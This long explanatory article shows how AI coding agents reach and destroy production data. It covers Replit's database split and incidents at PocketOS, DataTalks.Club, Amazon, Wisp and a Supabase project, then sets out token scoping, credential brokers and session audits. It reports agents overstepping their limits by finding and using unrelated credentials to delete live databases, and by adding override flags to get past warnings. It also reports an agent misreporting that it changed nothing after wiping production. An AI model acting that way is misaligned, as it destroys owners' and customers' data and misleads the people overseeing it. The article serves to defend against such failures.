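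A more careful way to rename a column is in stages, which programmers call "expand and contract". The agent adds `mobile` next to `phone`, the site writes every new number to both, and somebody copies the old numbers across. A later release removes `phone`. No release both adds and removes a column, so each comparison is unambiguous. However, publishing doesn't carry over changes to rows, so the application's own code would have to copy the old numbers in production, or the owner would need to use the unsupported SQL console.

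### From the first beta to the last shared database

Replit was already testing a split between development and production databases before Lemkin lost his data. In the forum thread *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a reply says that Vic Kim is testing the split and links to a post on X where users could ask to join the test. The post's ID encodes the time of posting, which works out to 2 July 2025, about two weeks before the deletion. The incident therefore wasn't the source of the idea, though it probably sped up the launch.

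The public beta followed in late July for new applications only. heise reported that it should reach all users within a few weeks without their having to do anything. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) lists that week's changes, including a redesigned database panel that made it easier to tell the two databases apart. The same release gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, which Masad had said it lacked.

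The rest took far longer than a few weeks. On 4 December 2025, Replit began hosting new development databases on its own system, Helium, instead of with Neon. Older applications move to Helium automatically, but only when somebody opens them in the editor. Until then, the split isn't fully automatic, and Replit says the owner has to turn on "Create production database" while publishing. A customer who had read in July 2025 that no action was necessary could easily have missed this step.

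Remixed applications that still shared the original's development database were the hardest to separate. Remixing now creates a new database with its own copy of the data. For the older copies, Replit warned owners to move their published applications before 8 June 2026 "to avoid downtime or permanent data loss". It shut the shared databases down on that date, nearly eleven months after the deletion.

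The last step of the move copies the application's development data into a production database, and Replit's instructions warn that this overwrites any production data already there. The setting is useful for a site that has no production database yet, but if the clinic already had one, it would replace the real bookings with whatever the agent had left in development.

### What the split leaves out

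The split protects only databases that Replit manages. Suppose the clinic's owner keeps the patient records with Supabase, a separate database company, and adds the connection string to Secrets, where Replit stores an application's passwords. The application may now use that database, but Replit's database panel doesn't show it. Replit lists a secret named `SUPABASE_DATABASE_URL` as one sign of this arrangement. An agent that can read the string can do whatever the string's database role permits. If the string connects to the live database and the role can delete rows, the session fails the test for separation, even if the application also has a safe but unused pair of Replit databases.

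The owner can do the same thing without choosing a new name. According to Replit, a `DATABASE_URL` that the owner has added to Secrets can override the one Replit supplies. Some of these overrides are left over from an older setup and others are intentional, so Replit advises against deleting one merely because it differs from the managed connection. That's fair, but the owner still has to work out which database the agent is changing. Replit suggests asking the agent to find the variable the code uses and to list the names of any other database connections, without showing their values.

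The suggested prompt also has the agent display the five newest rows of the main production table so that the customer can compare them with the live site. At the clinic, this would put the names and phone numbers of five patients into a chat with a language model. The read replica wouldn't prevent this, because it is designed to let the agent read production rows and only stops it from changing them.

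When the database split launched, Digital Watch reported that Replit planned to extend it to Secrets, user logins and Object Storage, where applications keep uploaded files. The clinic's referral letters, for instance, would be in Object Storage and not in the `patients` table, so splitting the database wouldn't protect them.

### Reports of lost data since the split

Customers have continued to report in forum posts that Replit's agent deleted their data. Nobody has verified these reports, and the posts include no logs or finding from Replit.

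The most serious case is *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, in which a user claims that the agent erased a customer's database, then did it again after the user had told it never to do so. The user had waited 24 hours for support and feared that the period for restoring the data would run out. One person replied that the agent shouldn't be able to touch a separate production database, and asked whether the published application was still using the development one. Another blamed vague instructions, which doesn't explain much, since the agent shouldn't be able to delete a customer's data however vague its instructions are.

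In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, the agent told a user that the documents, chats and messages tables were empty. It had also found the users table empty and added a default user. The user had copies elsewhere and took it calmly, but asked whether Replit didn't now have safeguards against this.

A third user, in *Anyone else having trouble with their Database in Replit?*, was trying to publish when Replit asked for a development database that the user believed already existed. While trying to fix this, the agent deleted many rows. The user went back to an earlier version but still couldn't publish.

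These losses could have happened even with the split working as Replit describes. The application may have been an older one that still had a single database. The rows may have been in a development database that somebody had come to rely on. A migration may have dropped the rows when the application was published. An agent may also have got past the split, but none of the three accounts establishes that, and the third loss happened before the application was live. The reports are better evidence that customers still don't know which database their data is in than that the agent can write to production.

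### How other platforms carry changes to production

The database service from Netlify, a website host, stores each database migration as an SQL file in the project instead of comparing two databases at the end. A number in each file's name determines the order. When a developer proposes a code change, Netlify creates a preview of the site with an isolated copy of the production data and applies the new files to that copy. When the developer releases the change, Netlify applies the same files to production just before the new version goes live. If a file fails, the release stops.

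At the clinic, the agent would have to write a file containing the `RENAME COLUMN` command. Production would later run exactly that command, so nobody would need to work out ten days later what the agent had meant. But if the agent had written a file that drops `phone` and adds `mobile`, Netlify would run that too. The system records the agent's decision without prompting the owner about it, so it works better when somebody reads the file before production runs it.

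Even a correct rename can briefly cause errors, because the old version of the site may still look for `phone` after the column becomes `mobile`. Netlify recommends expand and contract for this reason. Archestra, a software company, built an automatic checker for the same problem in Drizzle migrations, because comparing two structures doesn't account for old and new copies of a program running at once.

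Netlify gives customers full access to their databases' connection details, so a customer who passes the production details to an agent undoes the separation between development and production, as on Replit.

*Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database* (Neubauer and Datta, 2026) describes how Prisma creates a preview and a separate database for every branch of the code that a developer uploads, except the main one. Separate databases let several people test conflicting migrations at once. Prisma doesn't copy production data into them, which protects patients' privacy but makes testing less likely to reveal the clinic's mistake. A migration that drops `phone` and adds `mobile` will run without errors on a database with no real patients in it, so the test won't show that the same migration would delete 800 phone numbers in production.

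WeWeb, a tool for building applications visually, provides separate databases for editing, staging and production, and lets developers copy one to another. WeWeb warns that a copy completely replaces the target database, including its records, table structure and users. Nothing has to be reconciled, so renamed columns cause no ambiguity, but copying the editing database over production would erase every appointment patients had booked since the two last matched.

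Superblocks, which sells an application builder to large companies, has the customer's IT department configure how changes reach production, so the person building an application doesn't need to understand databases. According to the company's *Introducing App Database on AWS*, Superblocks manages migrations between environments automatically, and production doesn't change until that person is certified to deploy and the application has passed the required policy checks. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the arrangement addresses the weakest point in Replit's, where the person approving a migration may be the one least able to judge it. It would be of little use to the clinic, because the owner also handles IT.

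## How do agents doing development work still reach production?

Replit can separate development and production in the databases it runs, but programmers who use a coding agent with their own hosting accounts must do this themselves. Between December 2025 and July 2026, agents damaged live systems in at least five such setups. Most reports of these incidents include the command that did the damage, and some include times to the minute. This makes them better evidence than the unverified forum posts about Replit, though nearly all come from someone with a product or reputation to protect.

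### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway.

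The agent needed a Railway token to do that. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token so that a command-line tool could add and remove web domains. The agent sent it to Railway's API with a `volumeDelete` request, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

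Railway's backups of the volume also appeared to be gone, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane published his account while the data was still missing, so it leaves out the recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database within days and that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Crane could easily have contradicted a false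 claim.

Later accounts differ on the details. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and still lists significant data loss. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token instead, and say the agent chose the deletion on its own while trying to fix something else.

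Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed and that nothing warned him this token could delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the company didn't make it obvious which to choose. A narrower token might not have helped much. Railway's project tokens are restricted to one project and environment, but a token for managing the live site's domains would presumably still have to cover the production environment, including its database. Crane would have needed either a token that could only change domains or a place to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it.

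When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. This is plausible, since the volume's ID didn't show which environment it belonged to, but Replit's agent gave Lemkin the same kind of after-the-fact explanation. The session had failed the test for separation before the agent guessed, because the agent could read a token that allowed it to delete production data.

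### One cloud account for two projects

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform, hosted on AWS, held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to the same AWS account. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata.

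The destructive command came from Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as databases and networks. Terraform keeps a state file listing the real resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.

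That evening went roughly as follows:

1. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. With an empty list to work from, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He was running the agent with its permission checks turned off, so it had already started creating them when he stopped it.
2. He told the agent to identify the new duplicates and delete only those, using Amazon's command-line tool.
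3. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new laptop and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Terraform's list now contained the course platform's real resources.
4. The agent suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap and let it go ahead.

The command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The automatic database snapshots also disappeared. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the restored database contained 1,943,200 rows.

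Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and the trouble did begin with a missing state file. The live system that Grigorev lost was the older course platform, although Fortune describes the agent as destroying the live environment of the new website it was updating. His post-mortem lists no production loss at the new site, AI Shipping Labs, where he wanted to remove the half-built duplicates.

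In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that the course platform's own development and production databases shared that state file too. A single command could delete both, even though they were separate databases.

Separate state files would have stopped the command that evening, but the agent could still have used the laptop's AWS login, through Amazon's own tool, to delete databases one at a time. Grigorev later gave the new website its own Terraform project, turned on deletion protection and began exporting backups to storage that doesn't depend on the database or on Terraform. He kept the single AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. He told Rootly that an agent working on anything serious should have no way to reach production, and that he knows his own setup falls short.

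Amazon had an incident with an agent's permissions in December 2025, although it disputes much of the reporting. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that AWS customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to a Reuters report carried by WIXX. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them and that the engineers hadn't needed a colleague's approval, according to the Financial Times text in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

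Amazon blames user error, in this case a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, several employees confirmed another incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

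The dispute is mostly about blame and scale. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the employees' description of an agent acting with its operator's permissions. But this is a weaker example than the others, because neither side has published the command and the agent may have been repairing a live system rather than doing development work. An employee said the engineers had let it resolve an issue. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

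### A live database used as scratch space

On 28 July 2026, a Claude Opus 5 agent reset the live database of a developer's personal project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer reported it on Reddit. Antipov's Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), gives the details.

The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. He had connected the agent directly to the production database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. About ten minutes into the session, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a Prisma database command, and passed the production database's address in the `--shadow-database-url` option.

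Versions of Prisma before Prisma 8 use a shadow database as scratch space. They run every migration in a project's migrations folder on this empty database to determine the structure that the migrations produce. Prisma usually creates the shadow database and deletes it afterwards. Hosting companies often don't allow that, so the user has to supply one, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's blog. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without confirmation, because it treats the contents as disposable.

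Suppose the owner of the physiotherapy clinic wants to know whether the live database still matches the project's migrations. The agent runs `prisma migrate diff`, and Prisma takes these steps:

1. It empties the shadow database.
2. It runs every migration in the folder there.
3. It compares the resulting structure with the live database's.
4. It prints the differences.

The patients' records are safe when the shadow is a spare database, because Prisma then only reads from the live one. If the agent gives the live address for both, step 1 deletes every patient and appointment record, and step 2 puts empty tables in their place.

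The command looks harmless because "diff" describes only the comparison, and the person running it expects only a list of differences. The option also requires a database address. If a session contains only one, the agent can easily use that one.

The reset affected all 22 tables and removed almost 130 records about tools, 21 comparison setups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` tables disappeared because the developer's migrations folder was out of date and didn't include them. The other 20 presumably came back empty. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

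Some reports of this mistake don't mention an agent. On Railway's forum, *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi) describes passing the production address to the same option and losing every table in a database with 66 applied migrations. *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) reports the same accident happening to another customer on 22 May 2026. That customer had no backup schedule, and the only manual backup was empty because it was made after the wipe.

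### What Prisma changed

Madden argues that deletions like these are failures of the tools more than of the agents. The forum posts support him on this command, since a person could make the same mistake. He also gives a good example of how warnings fail. When Prisma's older tools blocked a destructive change, the error message named the option that would override the block, and an agent trying to finish its task would often add it.

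Prisma already had some checks for agents. According to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, that version requires explicit confirmation when it detects Claude Code, Cursor, Replit or certain other agents running `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes a database. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. Both commands are obviously destructive. Eleven days later, `prisma migrate diff` emptied the developer's database without any check stopping it.

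Madden's post, published two days after the incident, presents Prisma 8 as a more thorough fix. The redesign was already well under way, and the 17 July announcement describes features of Prisma Next, the earlier name for Prisma 8. Prisma 8 has no reset command, and it doesn't use a shadow database, so an agent can't give the wrong address for one. It keeps a written description of every table and field, called a contract, and works out a migration by comparing two versions of the contract without connecting to any database.

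Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records which version of the contract the database matches. Each migration specifies the version it starts from, and Prisma refuses to run it on a database at any other version. Madden says this stops a migration when someone has supplied the wrong connection string.

That is true only if the two databases are at different versions. Suppose the clinic has just published a release, so development and production are both at version 12. The agent writes a migration to version 13 that drops the `phone` column, intending to try it in development, but the session has the production connection string. Production is at version 12, so the marker matches and Prisma does not block the migration. The clinic would keep its appointments but lose its patients' phone numbers.

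Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds production credentials from connecting directly and running arbitrary commands. Prisma plans a service called the Migration Runner for the databases it hosts. It would apply migrations remotely, so neither the developer nor the agent would need a login that can alter production. The service was still "coming soon" at the end of July 2026.

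### Production settings in a leftover folder

Wisp, which sells software for publishing blogs, had already lost its production database to the same Prisma command. Wisp published its post-mortem, *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, on 10 July 2026. This is the best documented of these cases because Wisp compared the database's records with the agent's saved session instead of relying on what the agent said afterwards.

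Wisp discovered the wipe when a returning user logged in and got a new account. The `User` table contained three rows, all created after the wipe. PostgreSQL's internal statistics showed almost no deleted rows, and the tables looked newly created, so something had dropped and rebuilt them. Tables that Prisma didn't manage still held months of data, which pointed to a Prisma command.

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the developer's computer. Wisp searched nearly 2,000 of these files and found one that contained this command:

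`npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

The agent had run it at 14:32:39 UTC. The first new account appeared in the empty database 72 seconds later.

Just before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Just afterwards, it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing. Prisma may have rebuilt the shadow database before reading the target, though this order is a guess. If so, it was comparing the new, empty production database with itself and would have found no differences, which would explain why the agent noticed nothing wrong.

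The agent was working in a Git worktree, an extra working copy of a project's code. The folder contained a `.env` file with the database owner's production login, which somebody had left there after an earlier debugging session. Wisp says the agent picked up the production credentials from that folder without searching for them.

This explains how the agent got access, but the agent apparently knew it was dealing with production. The command used a variable called `PROD`, and the agent's notes referred to "Prod", so it seems to have meant to inspect the live database and been wrong about what the command would do. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database*, published two days earlier, attributes the incident to a decision to give the agent production access after it had worked well in staging. Both accounts could be true if somebody wanted the agent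 to look at production and didn't realise that the file also let it make changes. Wisp doesn't clarify this, and neither post describes how Wisp recovered its data.

Wisp now gives the agent a read-only login and keeps the owner's login outside the working folder. With the read-only login, the agent could still have inspected production, but PostgreSQL would have blocked it from dropping the tables.

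### Four failures and their controls

The cases fall into four kinds of failure, each with a control that would have prevented the loss.

| Failure | Case | What let the agent reach production | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential found | PocketOS | A Railway token in an unrelated file | Keeping the token out of every file the session can read |
| An administrative authority shared | DataTalks.Club | An AWS login that controlled both projects | A separate AWS account for the new project, with its own login |
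| An administrative authority shared | Kiro | An engineer's overly broad permissions | A role for the agent that can't delete the live environment |
| A target mistaken | The Supabase project | The production address, given as the shadow database | A development database, and no production login in the session |
| A setting inherited | Wisp | The owner's login in a leftover `.env` file | A new settings file for each session, with only development credentials |

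A case can involve more than one failure. The PocketOS agent found a credential and, if its explanation is right, also mistook a production volume for a staging one. At DataTalks.Club, the swapped state file changed what `terraform destroy` would delete, so Grigorev approved the command thinking it had a different target. Wisp's agent inherited a setting and then gave Prisma a live database to use as scratch space.

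Agents can also act on the wrong target when no database is involved. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test copy, the agent followed 614 folder links that led back to the originals and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. Despite the instruction, the agent still had permission to delete the originals. Running it under a user account that could change only the copies would have prevented the loss.

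At PocketOS, Crane could have moved the domain token elsewhere, because the agent didn't need it for its task. The developer with the Supabase project had deliberately connected the agent to production so that it could repair the live site. He would have needed a second database for the agent to work on and a safe way to apply its repairs to the live one, since removing stray credentials wouldn't have protected him.

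## How can a development session be kept free of production credentials?

The clinic's owner can remove credentials that a development session doesn't need. But an agent that helps with hosting may need to read build logs or start a test copy of the site, which requires a credential from the company that also runs the live site. The owner then has to find a credential that works only in development.

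### Limiting a token by resource, operation and environment

A token's scope is the set of resources and operations that a service allows its holder to use. A service can limit scope by resource (one website, one database or a whole account), by operation (reading, creating or deleting) and by environment (development, staging or production). A request succeeds only if it falls within every limit. So neither a token that can delete anything, but only in development, nor a read-only production token can delete the clinic's real appointments.

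Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, issues four kinds of token. Railway's *Public API* recommends account tokens for personal scripts, workspace tokens for a team's shared automation and project tokens for deployments. (A workspace is a group of projects that a team manages together.) The fourth kind, OAuth tokens, is for outside programs. The user signs in to Railway in a browser and approves a list of permissions, and the program receives a token limited to those permissions.

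| Token | Resource | Operation | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Anything the user may do | All |
| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | Anything a workspace administrator may do | All |
| Project | One project | No stated limit | One |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects that the user picks | Viewer, member or administrator level | No limit of its own |

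After the deletion, Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that "every token is effectively root", meaning that each had an administrator's unlimited powers. He said Railway didn't limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. That was true of his token, which according to Abdelwahab was an account token, but Railway also offered tokens limited by resource and environment. An older edition of Railway's *Public API Reference*, which still lists "team tokens" instead of workspace tokens, already describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project.

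Crane was closer to the truth about operations. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token to give an agent, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. Project tokens don't seem to limit operations much either. In *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, 0xsikipon reports that they can create, update and delete volumes, but not rename them. These are users' posts, not official documentation, but they fit Railway's description of project tokens, which mentions only the project and the environment.

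Crane's token had no limit on operations, and it needed one because even a token restricted to the production environment could have deleted the database there. Keeping the database in a different project from the website might also have protected the database, because a project token for the website couldn't have reached it.

Railway customers may be able to limit what an agent's token can do by creating a second user. A reply in *API Token Read Only Access* says a token should inherit the access of the user it belongs to. Railway's *Project Members* describes a viewer role that has read-only access and can't see environment variables. If the clinic's owner invited a second user as a viewer and gave the agent that user's token, the agent should be able to inspect the hosting setup without changing it.

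Railway's OAuth tokens limit operations by scope. brezzy1337 reported in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that their token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that it must have been an OAuth token without administrator scope, and that personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely".

According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, an OAuth token gives a program the same access as a user with the approved role. None of the listed scopes is specific to an environment, so a token for a project covers both development and production. Administrators can mark production as restricted, which Abdelwahab says hides its variables, logs and settings from ordinary members. A member-level OAuth token should then be unable to see them either, although members can still deploy to a restricted environment by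 pushing code. In the forum thread *Feedback*, one customer asks for finer control that would let developers change services in development but only read logs in production.

Other companies offer narrower tokens, but customers don't always get them by default. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, lets customers restrict a token for its Flagship product to one application and to evaluating, reading or writing. The menu starts at "Entire Account", so customers who don't change the setting get the broader token.

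People also switch to broader tokens to get past errors. Someone using a project token to rename a volume has to switch to a workspace or account token. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, Railway's support told jjao to replace a workspace token with an account token, which solved the problem. A developer may never notice that a token is too broad, because only a token that is too narrow causes an error within seconds.

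### Credentials that expire

Crane's token was also long-lived. If it had expired an hour after he created it, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it in that unrelated file. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse of a token that is still valid, though, and the deletion took only nine seconds.

Railway introduced OAuth sign-in for outside platforms in January 2026. Until then, those platforms had to ask users to create an API key with the right scope and paste it in (Railway, 2026). Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour, but a program can also request a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without the user signing in again. A refresh token saved in a file is therefore a lasting secret, like an API key, although the user can revoke it.

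A short-lived credential is less useful as a safeguard if its holder can use it to create a permanent one. In *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, meetz016 describes a deployment program that couldn't create a project token on Railway. Railway's support bot explained that the company blocks all OAuth tokens from creating project tokens, because a project token would keep working after the user revoked the program's access.

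### How a pipeline can deploy without a stored secret

If the agent has no production credential, something else has to release its work. Many teams use a deployment pipeline, a program that tests and publishes code automatically. Traditionally, the pipeline used a permanent cloud key stored in its settings. With workload identity, the pipeline instead proves which job it is running, and the cloud provider gives that job a temporary credential.

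Suppose the clinic's booking site runs on Railway, but its public information pages are files stored on AWS. The owner keeps the code in a GitHub repository called `clinic/booking`, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, publishes the pages.

The owner first tells AWS to trust identity tokens from GitHub and creates an AWS role for publishing. The role has two policies. As AWS explains, the trust policy specifies who can assume the role, and the permissions policy specifies what they can then do. The owner also creates a GitHub environment called `production`, a named deployment target with its own rules. Following the current instructions from GitHub and AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, each release then goes like this:

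1. A push to the repository starts a job. The workflow file, which contains the pipeline's instructions, assigns the job to the `production` environment and gives it the `id-token: write` permission. Despite the name, this only lets the job request an identity token.
2. GitHub gives the job a signed identity token. Its subject field reads `repo:clinic/booking:environment:production`, and its audience field names AWS's token service.
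3. The job sends this token to AWS and asks to assume the publishing role. It needs no AWS credential to make the request.
4. AWS validates the token and compares the subject and audience with the role's trust policy.
5. If they match, AWS returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token. Together these work for one hour by default, and the owner can choose anything from 15 minutes to 12 hours.
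6. The job copies the new pages to storage and ends.

The owner never saves an AWS key on the laptop or in GitHub. For repositories created after 15 July 2026, the subject also includes permanent ID numbers for the owner and repository, as in `repo:clinic@123456/booking@456789:environment:production`. This presumably stops a stranger who takes over an abandoned repository name from also getting its cloud access.

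GitHub describes the cloud credential as valid only for a single job, but AWS makes it expire after a set time. If the credential lasts an hour and the job takes two minutes, anyone who copied it from the job could use it for another 58 minutes. The job can reduce this risk by attaching a session policy, which limits the credential to actions that both the policy and the role permit. For example, the policy for a job that only uploads pages could leave out permission to delete them.

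The agent can still affect production through the pipeline, because it can edit the workflow file. One of GitHub's sample trust policies ends in a wildcard, `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*`, which matches any branch, pull request or environment in the repository. With a policy like that, an agent that can push to even one branch could add a job that assumes the publishing role and deletes the clinic's pages.

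Naming the `production` environment in the trust policy isn't enough, because a workflow on the agent's branch could name the same environment. GitHub recommends adding protection rules that restrict which branches can deploy to the environment. The clinic's owner could allow only the main branch and merge the agent's changes personally. The agent's session would then pass the test for separation, provided the agent can't push to the main branch or change the rules.

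Google Cloud supports the same exchange. Its guide *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* gives a condition that accepts only workflows that belong to a named GitHub organisation and run on the main branch. It also shows how to grant the pipeline access to a single storage bucket instead of a whole project. Google warns against granting its very broad "basic" roles in production, but allows them for development and testing.

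### Credential brokers

A pipeline suits planned releases, but sometimes the owner wants the agent to use a live service during a session. A credential broker, a program that runs outside the agent's sandbox, allows this without revealing the secret to the agent. Like the proxy in the web version of Claude Code, it checks each request against a list of rules before attaching the credential.

If the broker holds a credential c and its rules permit the set of requests F, the session can perform A(c) ∩ F. The model never sees c, so it can't print it in a log, save it in a file or send it to a stranger. At PocketOS, the agent put the token into a request it had written itself. With a broker, it would have had no token, and its request would have succeeded only if the broker's rules allowed volume deletion.

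Railway's MCP server works partly like this. When an editor connects through Railway's command-line tool, the tool attaches the user's login to each request, so the editor's settings contain no long-lived credential. But the login is still on the same computer, so if the agent can run the tool directly, it can bypass the MCP server and do everything else the login allows. A proper broker has to keep the credential somewhere the agent can't reach.

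An agent can still do damage with the server's predefined tools. Railway lists tools that delete backups, reset database passwords and restore a database to an earlier time. Abdelwahab therefore greatly overstates the protection when writing that the server offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". If the agent mistook the clinic's live database for the test copy and restored it to yesterday's state, today's bookings would disappear. A broker would forward that request correctly, without revealing any password, because restoring a database is a permitted operation.

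Railway marks some tools as destructive so that the agent's software can prompt the user for approval before running them, but this works only if the software acts on the marks. A version of the server that runs on the user's computer shows a preview and then requires the setting `confirm: true`, which the agent could supply itself. Railway advises customers to use the server only in non-critical environments where possible.

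A broker can also leak the secrets it is supposed to protect. One of Railway's sample prompts asks the agent to fetch a project's environment variables and save them to a `.env` file. If those are the production variables, the agent gets the live connection string. The broker's rules therefore need to block requests that return credentials as well as requests that delete things.

Some brokers also require a person's approval. Glama's *Railway Guardrail MCP* describes a small server, built for one company's projects, that holds a single Railway token, requires a person to approve irreversible actions, and records who started and approved each action. Railway's own connector for Claude also requires explicit confirmation for destructive actions. Anthropic's page on the connector describes it as limited to the projects and workspaces that the user's account can reach, but for someone who works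 alone, those include the whole live site.

### Separate accounts, and the login that opens both

Token scopes and brokers' rules are easy to get wrong, and a separate cloud account for each environment makes such mistakes less dangerous. A temporary AWS credential works on resources in the account that owns its role, so an agent with broad permissions in a development account still can't delete a production database in another account unless someone with authority in that account grants it access. The owner can then let the agent create and destroy resources in development without checking every permission. Separate projects can serve a similar purpose on Google Cloud and Railway.

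This protection disappears if the session can use an administrator's login that covers both accounts. Suppose the clinic's owner moves the development site to a second Railway workspace but keeps the same Railway account. The owner's login and any account token give access to both workspaces. If either is on the laptop, the agent can delete the production database as easily as before.

A workspace token is safer in this arrangement because it gives access to only one workspace. It covers everything in that workspace, including projects the company has hidden from most of its staff. So if development and production are separate projects in the same workspace, the token gives access to both. Railway's *Access groups* recommends giving workspace tokens only to people who could be made administrators.

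The clinic's owner could use two Railway accounts, one that belongs only to the development workspace and one for production. The production login would stay in a browser on another device, or at least under a computer user account that the agent can't read. Keeping two logins might be annoying for such a small site, but without them the second workspace does little to protect the patients' records from the agent.

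### Auditing a session

The owner can now list every credential the agent could use on the laptop. They will probably be in environment variables, the project's settings files, files in the home directory, connected tool servers and SSH keys (files that let a program log in to another computer). It is safer to make the list in an ordinary terminal and record only names and locations, because an agent asked to list credentials might copy their values into the conversation.

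Some tokens will have no label. Railway's documentation includes harmless requests that help identify them. A request for the user's own name and email works only with an account token, while a different request can use a project token to look up the IDs of its project and environment. The owner also has to look up what each credential can fetch or create, since someone may be able to use one credential to get another.

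Suppose the audit finds nine credentials or connections.

| What the session can use | What it can change in production | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| `booking_dev` connection string in `.env` | Nothing | Keeps it |
| Test key for the email service | Nothing | Keeps it |
| Production connection string in `.env.production` | Patient and appointment records | Changes the password and deletes the file |
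| Railway account token in an old script | Everything on Railway | Deletes the token on Railway's website |
| Railway command-line login | Everything on Railway | Signs out and uses the development account |
| Railway MCP server, connected through that login | Backups, database passwords and deployments | Reconnects it with OAuth, from the development account |
| SSH key registered with Railway | Whatever a command on the live server can change | Removes the key from the production account |
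| GitHub login | The booking site and the public pages | Protects the main branch and gives the agent a narrower token |
| AWS administrator login | The public pages and the publishing role | Signs out and uses a role in a development account |

The SSH key is easy to overlook because it isn't a token or a password. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a release that lets ordinary SSH programs connect to Railway services. The agent could use one of these programs to open a command line on the live booking site and read its environment variables, including the production connection string. Customers can also register a key for a whole workspace, so removing one person's keys may leave another that works.

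A GitHub login can be used to change production, even though GitHub doesn't store the clinic's patient records. Railway can automatically deploy code pushed to a chosen branch. If that is the main branch, the agent can publish a faulty booking page, or one that deletes appointments, by pushing code. Branch protection prevents this only if the agent can't turn it off. An agent using the owner's GitHub login could do so, so the agent needs a token that can push code but not change the repository's settings.

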